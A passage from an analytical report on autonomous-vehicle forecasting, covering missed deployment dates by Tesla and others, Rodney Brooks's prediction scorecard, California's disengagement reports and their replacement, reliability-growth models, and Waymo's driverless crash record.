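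A small group of owners received a test version of Autosteer on city streets in October 2020. *Tesla Launches “Autosteer On City Streets” For FSD* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that Tesla's website described the feature as "coming soon" until September 2023. Removing that label completed the list in the United States and Canada, nearly four years after the target. On the same website, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's 2026 page for Britain still lists the feature as "upcoming", so the score depends on the country as well as the software.

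Musk had also been giving dates for full autonomy, which the list was supposed to lead to. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks relays several from the journalist Victor Luckerson, all of which Musk missed. In 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy by 2017, with regulators' approval a year later. In 2016 he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 he said that people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In April 2019 he predicted that a million cars needing no human attention would be on the road the following year.

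Musk came much closer with a later forecast, in October 2024, when he said he expected driverless Teslas to be giving paid rides in 2025. Tesla did open a taxi service in Austin in 2025, but with an employee in the front passenger seat. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) puts the original fleet at 30 cars. Musk said in October 2025 that Austin would have 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November that the fleet would double, which would have meant 60. In mid-December some cars apparently drove around the city empty, but paying riders still had a safety monitor in the car.

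Tesla's safety statistics for the driverless service begin on 22 January 2026, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If public rides without a monitor also began that day, Musk missed his forecast date by three weeks. But the change was gradual, and as late as August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet seemed to be running fully autonomously. A forecast of "next year" that is repeated every year will eventually be almost right, so the last forecast does little to make the earlier ones more credible.

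The service then spread quickly. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with no safety monitor in the car (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). By 19 November, San Antonio had become the eighth, and all eight were in Texas and Florida (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying riders in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's taxis still have drivers.

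It's harder to tell how far the cars have gone without supervision. Tesla's July figure was 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later the company announced a million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), an increase of about 100,000 a week. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which would require an average of nearly 700,000 a week since early September. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not explain whether the total includes supervised driving or tests. The fleet may have grown that fast, but it seems at least as likely that Tesla changed what it counts.

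Tesla also reports that the service caused no injuries up to 18 October. Human drivers injure someone once every 1.5 million miles, so Tesla would need about 4.5 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its cars injure people no more often. The fleet had passed one million miles about six weeks before that date, so the record may still be too short.

Some people doubt that the cars are really driverless. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's blog post, counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and questions whether the system is really at level 4. According to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), Musk said at the meeting on 3 December that staff move stuck cars remotely. A car can be driverless and still need that kind of help, but not if remote staff have to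 take over in traffic. Five crash reports are too few to show which kind of intervention is typical of the fleet.

People who bought the option in 2019 are still waiting for unsupervised driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported in October that Tesla now promises it in customers' own cars next year. The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with Tesla's older computer. Musk had said in January 2017 that every Tesla built since October 2016 had the hardware for at least level 4, but those cars may have needed a more powerful computer from the beginning, which the list of software features didn't include.

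Tesla plans to sell a few Cybercabs to the public in December 2026 for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the driving software, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). The software that would let an owner free a stuck Cybercab is not finished.

### Dates from the rest of the industry

Musk's record is unusually bad, so the next table covers six forecasts by others, made by companies, an engineer and a government official. Each has two scores, one for limited deployment, meaning driverless cars carrying the public in at least one place, and one for the general use that most listeners would have understood. A company's forecast about its own cars is scored only on those cars.

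| Forecaster | Forecast | Limited deployment on time? | General use on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary, September 2015 | In use all over the world within ten years | Yes, in parts of a few countries | No |
| Toyota, October 2015 | First models that drive themselves on highways by 2020 | No. A system that the driver must supervise followed in 2021 | No |
| Baidu, January 2016 | Large numbers on the road within three years | No. Permits for paid driverless rides came in August 2022 | No |
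| Ford, August 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles by 2021 | No. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | No |
| General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, November 2017 | Taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | No. Public rides began in San Francisco in early 2022 | No |
| Chris Urmson, former head of Google's project | So plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence | Yes, by Waymo near Phoenix | No |

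Two of the six forecasts came true in the limited sense, and none did in the general sense. Both successes were forecasts about the whole field, which any company could fulfil, whereas a company that forecasts its own product has only one chance. Two of the late forecasts would have been roughly right about the first public service if doubled. General Motors gave itself about two years and Cruise needed a little over four, while Baidu gave itself three and needed six and a half.

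Urmson's later forecasts show how much the two senses differ. By 2019, when he ran the driverless-truck company Aurora, he was saying that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as a correction from somebody who knew how hard the problem was. A reader replied beneath the essay with other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments, and tens of thousands of vehicles, within five years. Brooks answered that this read too much into Urmson's words, because the long estimate was about level 5. The reader had a point, because small deployments began the following year. But the tens of thousands of vehicles did not arrive within five years, since Waymo had only 1,500 in May 2025. Urmson's longer forecast can't be judged before 2049.

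In 2017, Brooks also collected 20 predictions by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled, even late. He objects to calling a car self-driving if remote staff help it when it gets into difficulty, so a more lenient judge might count one or two as fulfilled.

Collections like these are a poor basis for estimating an industry-wide error rate, because people who assemble failed predictions usually start with the failures and don't count the forecasts that came true. The six in the table are well known partly because most of them went wrong. Musk's forecasts also make up a large part of some collections, and since they all rest on one man's theory of the problem, a dozen of them are closer to one independent observation than to twelve.

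Timing adds another bias. A list compiled in 2020 can include a failed five-year forecast from 2015 but not a twenty-year forecast from the same year, because nobody knows yet whether the longer one was right. In 2013, for example, the American Insurance Information Institute expected truly autonomous vehicles to populate the roads in 15 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2033, and that forecast might prove fairly accurate. Leaving out such long-range forecasts until they fall due makes forecasters as a group look hastier than they were.

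Accurate forecasts are also less newsworthy than failed ones. Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and it did. It then promised five more cities for 2026, and had riders in all of them by February. These were short-range plans for a system that already worked elsewhere, so their timing was easier to predict than that of an invention. But a fair count of company announcements would include them.

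### Forecasts that did better

Pomerleau's group expected driverless service 10 to 20 years after the trip, and it came after 25. The wait was a quarter longer than the group's upper figure, a proportionally small error compared with Musk's, whose two years from 2015 turned into ten. In a new forecast in July 2015, Pomerleau said that commercially available autonomous vehicles were probably five or ten years away, and driverless service opened in Phoenix five years and three months later.

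Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's project, said in October 2010 that deployment was more than eight years away. By then the cars had covered 140,000 test miles, according to *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (Tobe, 2010), and had completed all ten of the founders' routes. The public service opened ten years later, almost to the day. Thrun's forecast gave only a minimum, so any later date would also have fit it, but the minimum was useful. Google's official forecast became less accurate as the company gained experience. Two years after Thrun's statement, it was planning to have its cars on the market by 2018 at the latest.

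These forecasters, too, are known today partly because their forecasts turned out well, which is the same selection problem in reverse. The best protection is to use a forecaster who publishes a full list in advance and then scores all of it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT and founded several robot companies, published such a list on 1 January 2018. He gave most items a year before which they would not happen, and promised to review them annually until 2050. In mid-2026 he settled several early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. The outcomes below use the definitions given earlier and sometimes differ from his verdicts.

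| Brooks's prediction for the United States | Not before | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Has not happened |
| Taxi services in ten major cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
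| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027, but by 2031 | No city is close |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| Taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major city | 2032 | Available in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Has not happened |

Brooks's worst miss is the taxi that goes wherever the rider wants. In 2018 he predicted that this would take until at least 2032, but by his own account Waymo had a service that looks and feels like it in San Francisco in 2024. He doesn't fully concede the miss. He puts the service under "hemming and hawing", a category he added later for things that seem to have happened but rely on hidden human help, and he adds that Waymo is more restrictive than a human driver about where it stops. His objection about remote staff has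 some force, because the companies rarely said how often staff stepped in, but riders could still summon a car with nobody in it.

On the first item he was wrong by less than three months, if the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city. He scores it as correct, again because people were still involved.

He also misjudged how driverless cars would succeed. Several of his predictions assume that cities would first rebuild roads for the cars, reserving lanes for them and closing districts to human drivers. In 2019 he wrote that autonomous cars would come through changes to infrastructure, and that these would take a long time. Waymo's cars instead entered ordinary traffic, without reserved lanes. His lower bounds on when reserved lanes and closed districts would appear have held up so far because hardly anyone has tried to create them, which does little to vindicate his forecasts.

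Brooks has been too cautious about the pace since then as well. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of doubling from five cities to ten during the year, and it tripled to 15. It would have to more than triple again to reach 50 by the end of 2027, so his prediction about 50 cities will probably hold. He also wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service", three weeks before the company's driverless statistics begin. In mid-2026 he mocked Tesla's gold-painted Cybercabs for having drivers inside or in a chase car behind. The Cybercab had not yet opened to riders, but Tesla was already reporting hundreds of thousands of unsupervised miles in its other cars.

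Still, his errors are smaller than those of most executives, and he has been right when his view was unpopular. In May 2019 he responded to Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis by correctly forecasting that Tesla would have no taxis without a safety driver at the end of 2020. He argued that "average case performance does not include edge case performance" and that edge cases delayed deployment, an explanation that can be checked against the cases in this report.

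### Why the dates slipped

Tesla's case allows a rough test of that explanation, because we can date the arrival of the skill separately from the arrival of reliability. When the company published its list in February 2019, its cars could not drive themselves on city streets. Twenty months later, some owners had software that could do so to a limited extent. Tesla began removing safety monitors from its taxis another 63 months after that. About three quarters of the delay therefore came after the missing skill existed in some form. The split is approximate because the early software was far from finished, but a list that records only whether a feature exists would cover only the first 20 months.

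Some skills took much longer than twenty months. RALPH failed on unmarked roads in 1995, and in 2015 Delphi's chief technology officer said that cameras still needed to recognize a larger variety of lane markings. Delphi's car needed help in a construction zone, and eleven years later Waymo was barred from California's freeways because of problems in construction zones. This could be called a missing skill or insufficient reliability, since Waymo's cars do get through most construction zones.

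Forecasters often expected regulators to cause delays. Musk's 2015 forecast allowed two years for the technology and another for approval. Regulation clearly affects where the cars run. Kothari attributes Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to the lighter rules there, and the drivers in its Bay Area cars to California's rules. Regulation also accounts for some recent delay abroad. In January 2026 Musk expected Europe and China to approve the supervised version of the software in February, and in December he was hoping for approval that month, according to 刘. But regulation can't explain most of the seven years. Texas had few regulatory obstacles, yet Tesla kept employees in its Austin taxis. California has stricter rules, but it let Waymo carry the public without drivers more than three years before Tesla did so in Texas.

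Cost affects how fast a service spreads more than when it starts. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money, since a company that replaces drivers with remote assistants, cleaners and roadside helpers does not save all of the drivers' wages. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. By Brooks's figures, Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025, while its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. Few companies can spend on that scale for long, so a forecast about a particular developer also depends on how long its owner will keep funding it.

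Ford ended its investment in Argo AI in October 2022, before it had a public service. It said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and moved its money into driver assistance. Cruise was already carrying the public in San Francisco and other cities when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and disbanded it in December 2024. In May 2025 Brooks photographed one of the old cars at a charging station in the Bay Area, where General Motors was apparently using them to collect data, with people in the driver's seat.

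## Disengagement rates as a predictor

The figures Cruise filed with California made it look like one of the most reliable self-driving developers in the United States in the years before General Motors closed it. From 2014 until 2026, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and disengagements each year. Several of those companies had opened driverless services by the time the requirement ended, so we can check whether the figures predicted which companies would do so, and when.

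### What companies had to report

The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. Each reporting year ran from December to November, so "2019" means December 2018 to November 2019. Companies had to report each car's monthly mileage and, for each disengagement, the type of road, the circumstances in plain language, and whether the car or a person had initiated it.

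The companies decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year. The company then simulated what the car would have done if left alone, and reported only the cases that would have been unsafe. In 2016 it reported 124, or one every 5,128 miles. If "many thousands" means 5,000, the drivers took over about once every 130 miles.

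Waymo also used the simulations to calculate a more direct measure of safety, how often its cars would have hit something without the takeovers. The total fell from 13 times in 2015 to nine in 2016. Per mile, that is a drop of slightly more than half, while reported disengagements per mile fell by three quarters. The collision counts are too small to measure the improvement well, but they show that two reasonable measures of the same cars can suggest quite different rates of progress.

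Companies did not have to report tests of systems below level 3, or driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They also didn't have to report disengagements under deployment permits, as the California DMV noted when it released the last of the annual reports. As a result, a company's best cars tended to drop out of the data just as they became good enough for service. Test mileage in California fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* attributes the drop mainly to Waymo moving from testing to deployment.

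California's disengagement reports covered only part of Waymo's testing. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) reported that Waymo drove nearly two million miles across the country in 2017, of which 352,545, about 18%, were in California.

The table shows miles per disengagement for selected years, as the companies reported them to the state. The 2018 figures come from VentureBeat, and those for 2019 and 2020 from The Robot Report. The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and those for 2025 from *New CA DMV Numbers* by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. For 2021, Waymo's figure is calculated from a rate given by TechYes, and the other two are round numbers from Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022).

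| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro | Pony.ai | AutoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | | | | | |
| 2016 | 5,128 | | | | | |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 | | | | |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | 1,922 | 1,028 | 1,022 | |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 | 6,476 | 10,685 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 5,034 | 10,738 | 20,367 |
| 2021 | 7,900 | 40,000 | | | | 50,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements | 177,602 | | | No disengagements |
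| 2025 | 19,234 | Closed | 60,682 | 646 | | |

(Waymo's 2023 figure uses only miles with a safety driver on board. Adding its driverless test miles would raise it to about 22,900.)

### Did the leaders get there first?

The 2018 ranking by miles per disengagement predicted fairly well which companies would go driverless first. Of the nine companies whose 2018 rates VentureBeat gives, only Waymo and Cruise averaged more than 2,000 miles per disengagement, and they became the first two to carry the public without drivers in the United States. Waymo opened in Phoenix in October 2020 and Cruise in San Francisco in February 2022, according to *Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear* (Vanian, 2022). Uber ranked last, with 0.4 miles per disengagement, and sold its self-driving division to Aurora in December 2020.

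The middle of the ranking was much less informative. Baidu averaged 205 miles per disengagement in 2018, about a ninth of Zoox's distance, but it had permits for paid driverless rides in China by August 2022, years before Zoox opened in Las Vegas. Baidu had only four cars testing in California in 2019, while its main fleet covered 23 Chinese cities. Aurora averaged about 90 miles in 2018 and ranked twelfth in 2020, but it was hauling freight without a driver in 2025. Argo AI ranked fifth in 2020 and closed two years later without launching a driverless public service.

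By 2021 the ranking was misleading even at the top. Pandaily's *Chinese Auto Firms Shine in California DMV's Autonomous Driving Reports* put AutoX first, Cruise second, DiDi third, Argo AI fourth and Waymo eighth, but only Waymo carried the American public without drivers during that reporting year. Because AutoX, DiDi and Argo AI had each needed just one takeover, Pandaily inferred that the three had "almost realized complete autonomous driving", but Argo AI closed eight months later.

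In 2023 Zoox reported driving ten times as far between disengagements as Waymo, but two years later it was giving public rides on only a few streets. Cruise reported no disengagements in more than 2.6 million miles in 2023, the same year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. The Robot Report said it was unclear why Cruise reported none, and warned that this didn't mean none had happened.

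Some of these rankings are mostly noise. AutoX's third place in 2020 rested on two disengagements in 40,734 miles. If disengagements occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for its true average is 5,600 to 168,000 miles per disengagement. The interval for Waymo, which had 21 disengagements, is about 20,000 to 48,000 miles, so the data can't show which was more reliable. IDTechEx made the same point about AutoX's 2021 result, which one more disengagement would have halved.

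Zoox's lead over Waymo in 2023 is too large for chance to explain, though. Zoox had only four disengagements, but even the bottom of its range, 69,000 miles per disengagement, is four times Waymo's figure. The Robot Report suggests that Waymo's driving was harder because its service area was larger and more varied. The two companies may also have counted disengagements differently.

### Waymo's trend and the opening in Phoenix

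A company's trend should be a more reliable predictor than its rank, because definitions and routes probably vary less from year to year within a company than they do between companies. Waymo's record is a clean test of this. When it opened in Phoenix, its latest published figure was 13,219 miles per disengagement, for 2019. That was 2.6 times the 2016 figure, a doubling every 26 months.

The obvious thresholds for turning that into a date are the human rates used earlier, one minor collision every 100,000 miles or one police-reported accident every 500,000. Waymo's trend would have reached the first in late 2025 and the second at the end of 2030, which are five and ten years too late respectively.

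A threshold of 13,000 miles per disengagement, chosen with hindsight, gives the right date for Phoenix but doesn't work elsewhere. Cruise averaged 20,110 miles in the second half of 2019 but didn't open for another two years, by which time it was reporting about 40,000. Waymo, which already had a driverless service in Phoenix, opened in San Francisco in 2022, when its latest annual figure was only 7,900. The figures at these three openings differ by a factor of five.

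Waymo's figure became almost four times worse in 2021. The company attributed this to a new vehicle, and Templeton thinks a shift in testing from Silicon Valley to the streets of San Francisco may also have contributed. A forecaster watching the figure would have thought Waymo was getting worse when it was preparing to expand to a second city. The figure has changed little since 2023 and was still below its 2020 level in 2025, even though the public service had grown enormously over several years.

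The reports covered California, but the first service opened in Arizona, which didn't require companies to disclose disengagements. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles in Phoenix and lists every contact between Waymo's cars and anything else, plus the contacts that simulation suggested would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Those events are much easier to compare with human crashes than disengagements are. But the paper came out within weeks of the service's opening, too late to help anyone predict it.

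### Merkel's forecast

In 2018, Merkel asked whether software reliability growth models, on which Koopman's surprise metric is also partly based, could at least predict disengagements. Merkel fitted two of these models to monthly data from Waymo, which had driven over 1.4 million test miles in California, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. No other company had reached 10,000 test miles there.

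The more successful was the Musa–Okumoto model. It treats failures as random events whose rate falls by a constant proportion with every failure found, presumably because each one leads to a repair. Let $\mu$ be the number of failures so far, $\lambda_0$ the initial rate per mile, and $\theta$ the proportional drop per failure. (If $\theta$ is 0.01, every failure lowers the rate by about 1%.) Then

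$$\lambda(\mu) = \lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}.$$

The rate is also the speed at which failures accumulate with miles driven, $\tau$, so $d\mu/d\tau = \lambda_0 e^{-\theta\mu}$. Solving this with no failures at the start gives the formula that Merkel fitted:

$$\mu(\tau) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + \lambda_0\theta\tau).$$

The Gompertz model produces an S-shaped curve, in which testers find failures slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. It fitted the data worse than the Musa–Okumoto model did. Its standard error, which measures the typical gap between curve and data, was 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise, compared with 2.5 for both companies under Musa–Okumoto.

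Merkel then fitted the models to the first two thirds of the months and compared the curves with the rest. The software could not find a plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The Musa–Okumoto forecasts were broadly right, though they predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, and the margins of error were wide, especially for Cruise. Cruise's disengagements were harder to forecast because it did most of its driving towards the end of the period, so the forecast had to cover many more miles than the data used to fit the model.

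The model has a consequence for anyone hoping for a date. Differentiating the formula gives the failure rate after $\tau$ miles, and turning that upside down gives the distance between failures:

$$\lambda(\tau) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\theta\tau}, \qquad M(\tau) = \frac{1}{\lambda(\tau)} = \frac{1}{\lambda_0} + \theta\tau.$$

The distance between disengagements grows linearly with miles driven. Once it is much larger than its starting value $1/\lambda_0$, a tenfold increase takes about ten times as many total miles. This is optimistic compared with the power-law tail discussed earlier, where a tenfold cut in the chance of meeting something new could take 100 times the miles.

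Later reports allow a longer test than Merkel could run. A straight line through Waymo's miles per disengagement for 2015 and 2017 rises by about 4,250 miles for every million test miles in California. Extending that line gives a crude version of the Musa–Okumoto forecast.

| Year | Miles per disengagement on the line | Miles per disengagement reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8,900 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 14,500 | 13,219 |
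| 2020 | 19,000 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 25,200 | 7,900 |

The line is drawn through only two points, yet it stays within 20% of the actual values for two years. Then it is much too low, and a year later it is three times the actual value. The model assumes that testing stays the same, but Merkel had warned that companies would probably move to harder conditions as their cars improved.

On the same line, going from 13,219 miles to 500,000 would take another 115 million test miles, or 79 years at Waymo's 2019 pace in California. Extending the doubling trend gave about 11 years. Both methods fit the past data, but the first estimate assumes a constant pace, while the doubling trend can continue only if the fleet drives more each year or learns more from each mile. Waymo was doing both, since it also drove in other states and ran far more miles in simulation than on roads. Merkel suggests that simulation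 may amplify road testing by letting engineers try many variations of a situation that a real car met once. Nobody outside the company could tell how large that effect was.

Suppose, however, that the forecast of disengagements had been perfect. It still wouldn't have given the date of a driverless service, because disengagements have no fixed relation to crashes. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier finding of one accident per 178 disengagements in data up to January 2017. By Bigelow's figures for the 2017 reporting year, Waymo had one crash per 16 disengagements and Cruise had one per five. In September and October of that year, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. (Many such crashes are the fault of other drivers, which makes the ratio even less useful as a guide to what the software did.)

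Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in self-driving cars, told Harris that he would want to know whether Waymo's car could have dealt with its own faults by pulling over. A car that can stop safely may be fit to run without a driver even if it fails fairly often, but one that needs a person within a second is not. California's reports counted both kinds of failure the same. A company can also launch on the streets where its cars do best while still testing, and disengaging, on the ones where they don't.

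### A myth, according to Cruise

Cruise's opinion of disengagement rates changed with its circumstances. In early 2018 a spokesperson told Bigelow that the company's "rapid rate of improvement" made it confident of deploying in 2019. In January 2020, just after Cruise missed that deadline, its co-founder Kyle Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. A year later another Cruise executive wrote that the company was proud of its improved rate, according to the Detroit News.

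Vogt still had a serious argument against using disengagement rates. In a post that GM Authority (2020) quotes, he wrote that in traffic above a certain complexity, it is "nearly impossible" for even a good safety driver to avoid touching the wheel. Drivers sometimes take over out of courtesy to other road users, or because they are unsure what the car will do. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* also reports his complaint that the measure pushes companies to test in easier places.

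By 2023 the figures mostly reflected such human decisions. Safety drivers initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements that year, and all four of Zoox's. A company could improve its score by hiring drivers who were less willing to take over, which regulators should not want. Templeton would like companies to tell their drivers to take over if anything seems at all scary, but companies that do so look worse in a published ranking. Merkel thought disengagements were a good way to track progress but warned against making them a threshold for approval, because companies might then discourage takeovers in marginal cases.

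Walker Smith is harsher, saying in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that comparing companies by disengagement rate is "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives it creates. He says a company could look good by registering in California and never testing, and even better by driving plenty of easy freeway miles there while doing its real testing in another state. Chris Urmson of Aurora raised a similar objection, asking whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads were comparable with 100 miles in Pittsburgh.

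Individual companies also changed what they counted as a disengagement. Apple reported every kind in the first half of 2018, including ordinary software warnings, and only significant ones in the second half, according to Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* Baidu's distance between disengagements rose from 205 miles in 2018 to about 18,000 in 2019. If the distance doubled every 20 months, an increase that large would take nearly 11 years. A change in roads or counting method seems more likely than a great leap in Baidu's technology.

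The best defence of the reports is that they were all the public had. Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardised measure of the technology available in the United States. Templeton thinks there usually isn't much to learn from them, but that they can still show how a company changes from one year to the next. He also uses them as a rough filter, since he thinks companies that went less than about 2,000 miles between disengagements were either counting minor events or running immature projects. It counts in the filter's favour that only Waymo and Cruise would have passed it in 2018.

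Comparing a company only with itself can still produce badly wrong forecasts, as with Cruise in 2017. It averaged 395 miles between disengagements in the first three months of the reporting year and 5,224 in the last three, a thirteenfold improvement in nine months. Easier roads are an unlikely explanation, because Cruise did nearly all of its testing in San Francisco. If the trend had continued, Cruise would have passed 500,000 miles in early 2019, which fits the launch date it was promising. But its average for the whole of 2018 was 5,205 miles. The improvement had stopped, at least on this measure, and there was no sign in the 2017 figures that it would.

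*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), which covers the following two years, found that Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles. But Waymo opened its service 16 months before Cruise did.

### California changes what it counts

The California DMV (2019) said that its disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology. In April 2026 it adopted new rules that replace the reports.

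Companies must now report a takeover only when the safety driver is responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department says it removed disengagement reporting because the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and mixed actual failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies had asked for the change, arguing that it would spare them from reporting large numbers of routine events unrelated to safety, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

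The old rule did not require reports of routine events, but the department now describes it as covering any deactivation. This suggests that, even after a decade, the regulator's definition of a disengagement differed from the one in the rule.

The new rules do fix one large gap by requiring companies to report system failures and mileage in deployment as well as in testing. Companies must also report crashes, driverless cars that get stuck, traffic violations for which police issue a notice, and hard braking during tests. When the California DMV proposed the rules, it defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, while decelerating at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. This measure doesn't require anyone to judge what the driver was thinking, so a company would find it harder to manipulate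 than a disengagement count.

The replacement for disengagements still leaves room for judgment, because someone has to decide whether the system malfunctioned. It may also miss the failures that matter most for the long tail. Suppose a car whose sensors and software are working normally misreads a strange scene, and the driver takes over. A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old rule would have counted that takeover if safety required it, but the new one might count it only if the car also braked hard or hit something.

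### What Tesla's owners recorded

California's reports contain almost no data on Tesla, because the system it sells to customers is level 2. In 2016 Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, but nearly all of them came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. In 2019 it reported 12.2 autonomous miles.

Tesla's customers filled some of the gap. The website Tesla FSD Tracker combines surveys of owners with data from two independent apps that log how far the cars go between disengagements. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used these data in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) to compare driving with other skills. METR usually measures a system's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the system completes in half of its attempts. For driving, METR counted an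 hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

If a car disengages at random, once every $m$ minutes on average, its chance of driving for $t$ minutes without a disengagement is $e^{-t/m}$. That equals one half when

$$t = m\ln 2 \approx 0.693\,m.$$

METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and assumed speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway. A car that averages 100 miles between disengagements would drive 50 city miles in 100 minutes and 50 highway miles in 50 minutes, so $m$ is 150 minutes and the time horizon is about 104 minutes.

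A horizon of 104 minutes means the car has an even chance of driving that long without needing its driver. On a 15-minute taxi ride, it would need its driver about one time in ten. To need one only once in 10,000 rides, it would have to average 100,000 miles between disengagements, or a thousand times as far.

METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, several times more slowly than the horizon for software tasks did. The 20-month halving time in the earlier examples comes from this estimate.

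METR acknowledges that owners may use the system only where they expect it to cope, which would make the cars look better than they are. If owners try harder drives as the system improves, the estimate will understate the rate of improvement. The owners who log their drives are also unlikely to be typical, and METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles. METR was more concerned that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, so Tesla's record doesn't show the best that self-driving cars could do. Waymo didn't publish the data METR needed to include it.

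Waymo's 2016 filing shows roughly how much the result would depend on what counts as a disengagement. At city speed, one reported disengagement every 5,128 miles converts to a time horizon of about 118 hours. Counting every time a driver grabbed the wheel, using the earlier guess of 5,000 times, would reduce the horizon to about three hours. Owners' logs probably resemble the second count, because a customer can't run a simulation afterwards to check whether a takeover was necessary.

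Tesla's taxis probably began carrying the public without a safety monitor in January 2026, about six months after METR's post. A trend that doubles every 20 months brings an improvement of 23% in six months, far too little to explain why the cars no longer needed a monitor. The taxis worked in a limited area with help from remote staff, and they may have run different software. Data from owners driving their own cars around the country would not reflect any of these differences.

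## What cars without drivers revealed

Disengagements stop once a car has no safety driver, because nobody on board can take over. Researchers can then measure how often the car crashes without a driver to intervene, blocks a road, or requests help from staff. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had a far better crash record than human drivers, but California banned them from freeways that November, mainly over failures that had injured nobody.

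### Crashes over 271 million miles

The newest comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own and covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It uses methods that Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can check the crash counts because companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but the mileage is Waymo's own figure.

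| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

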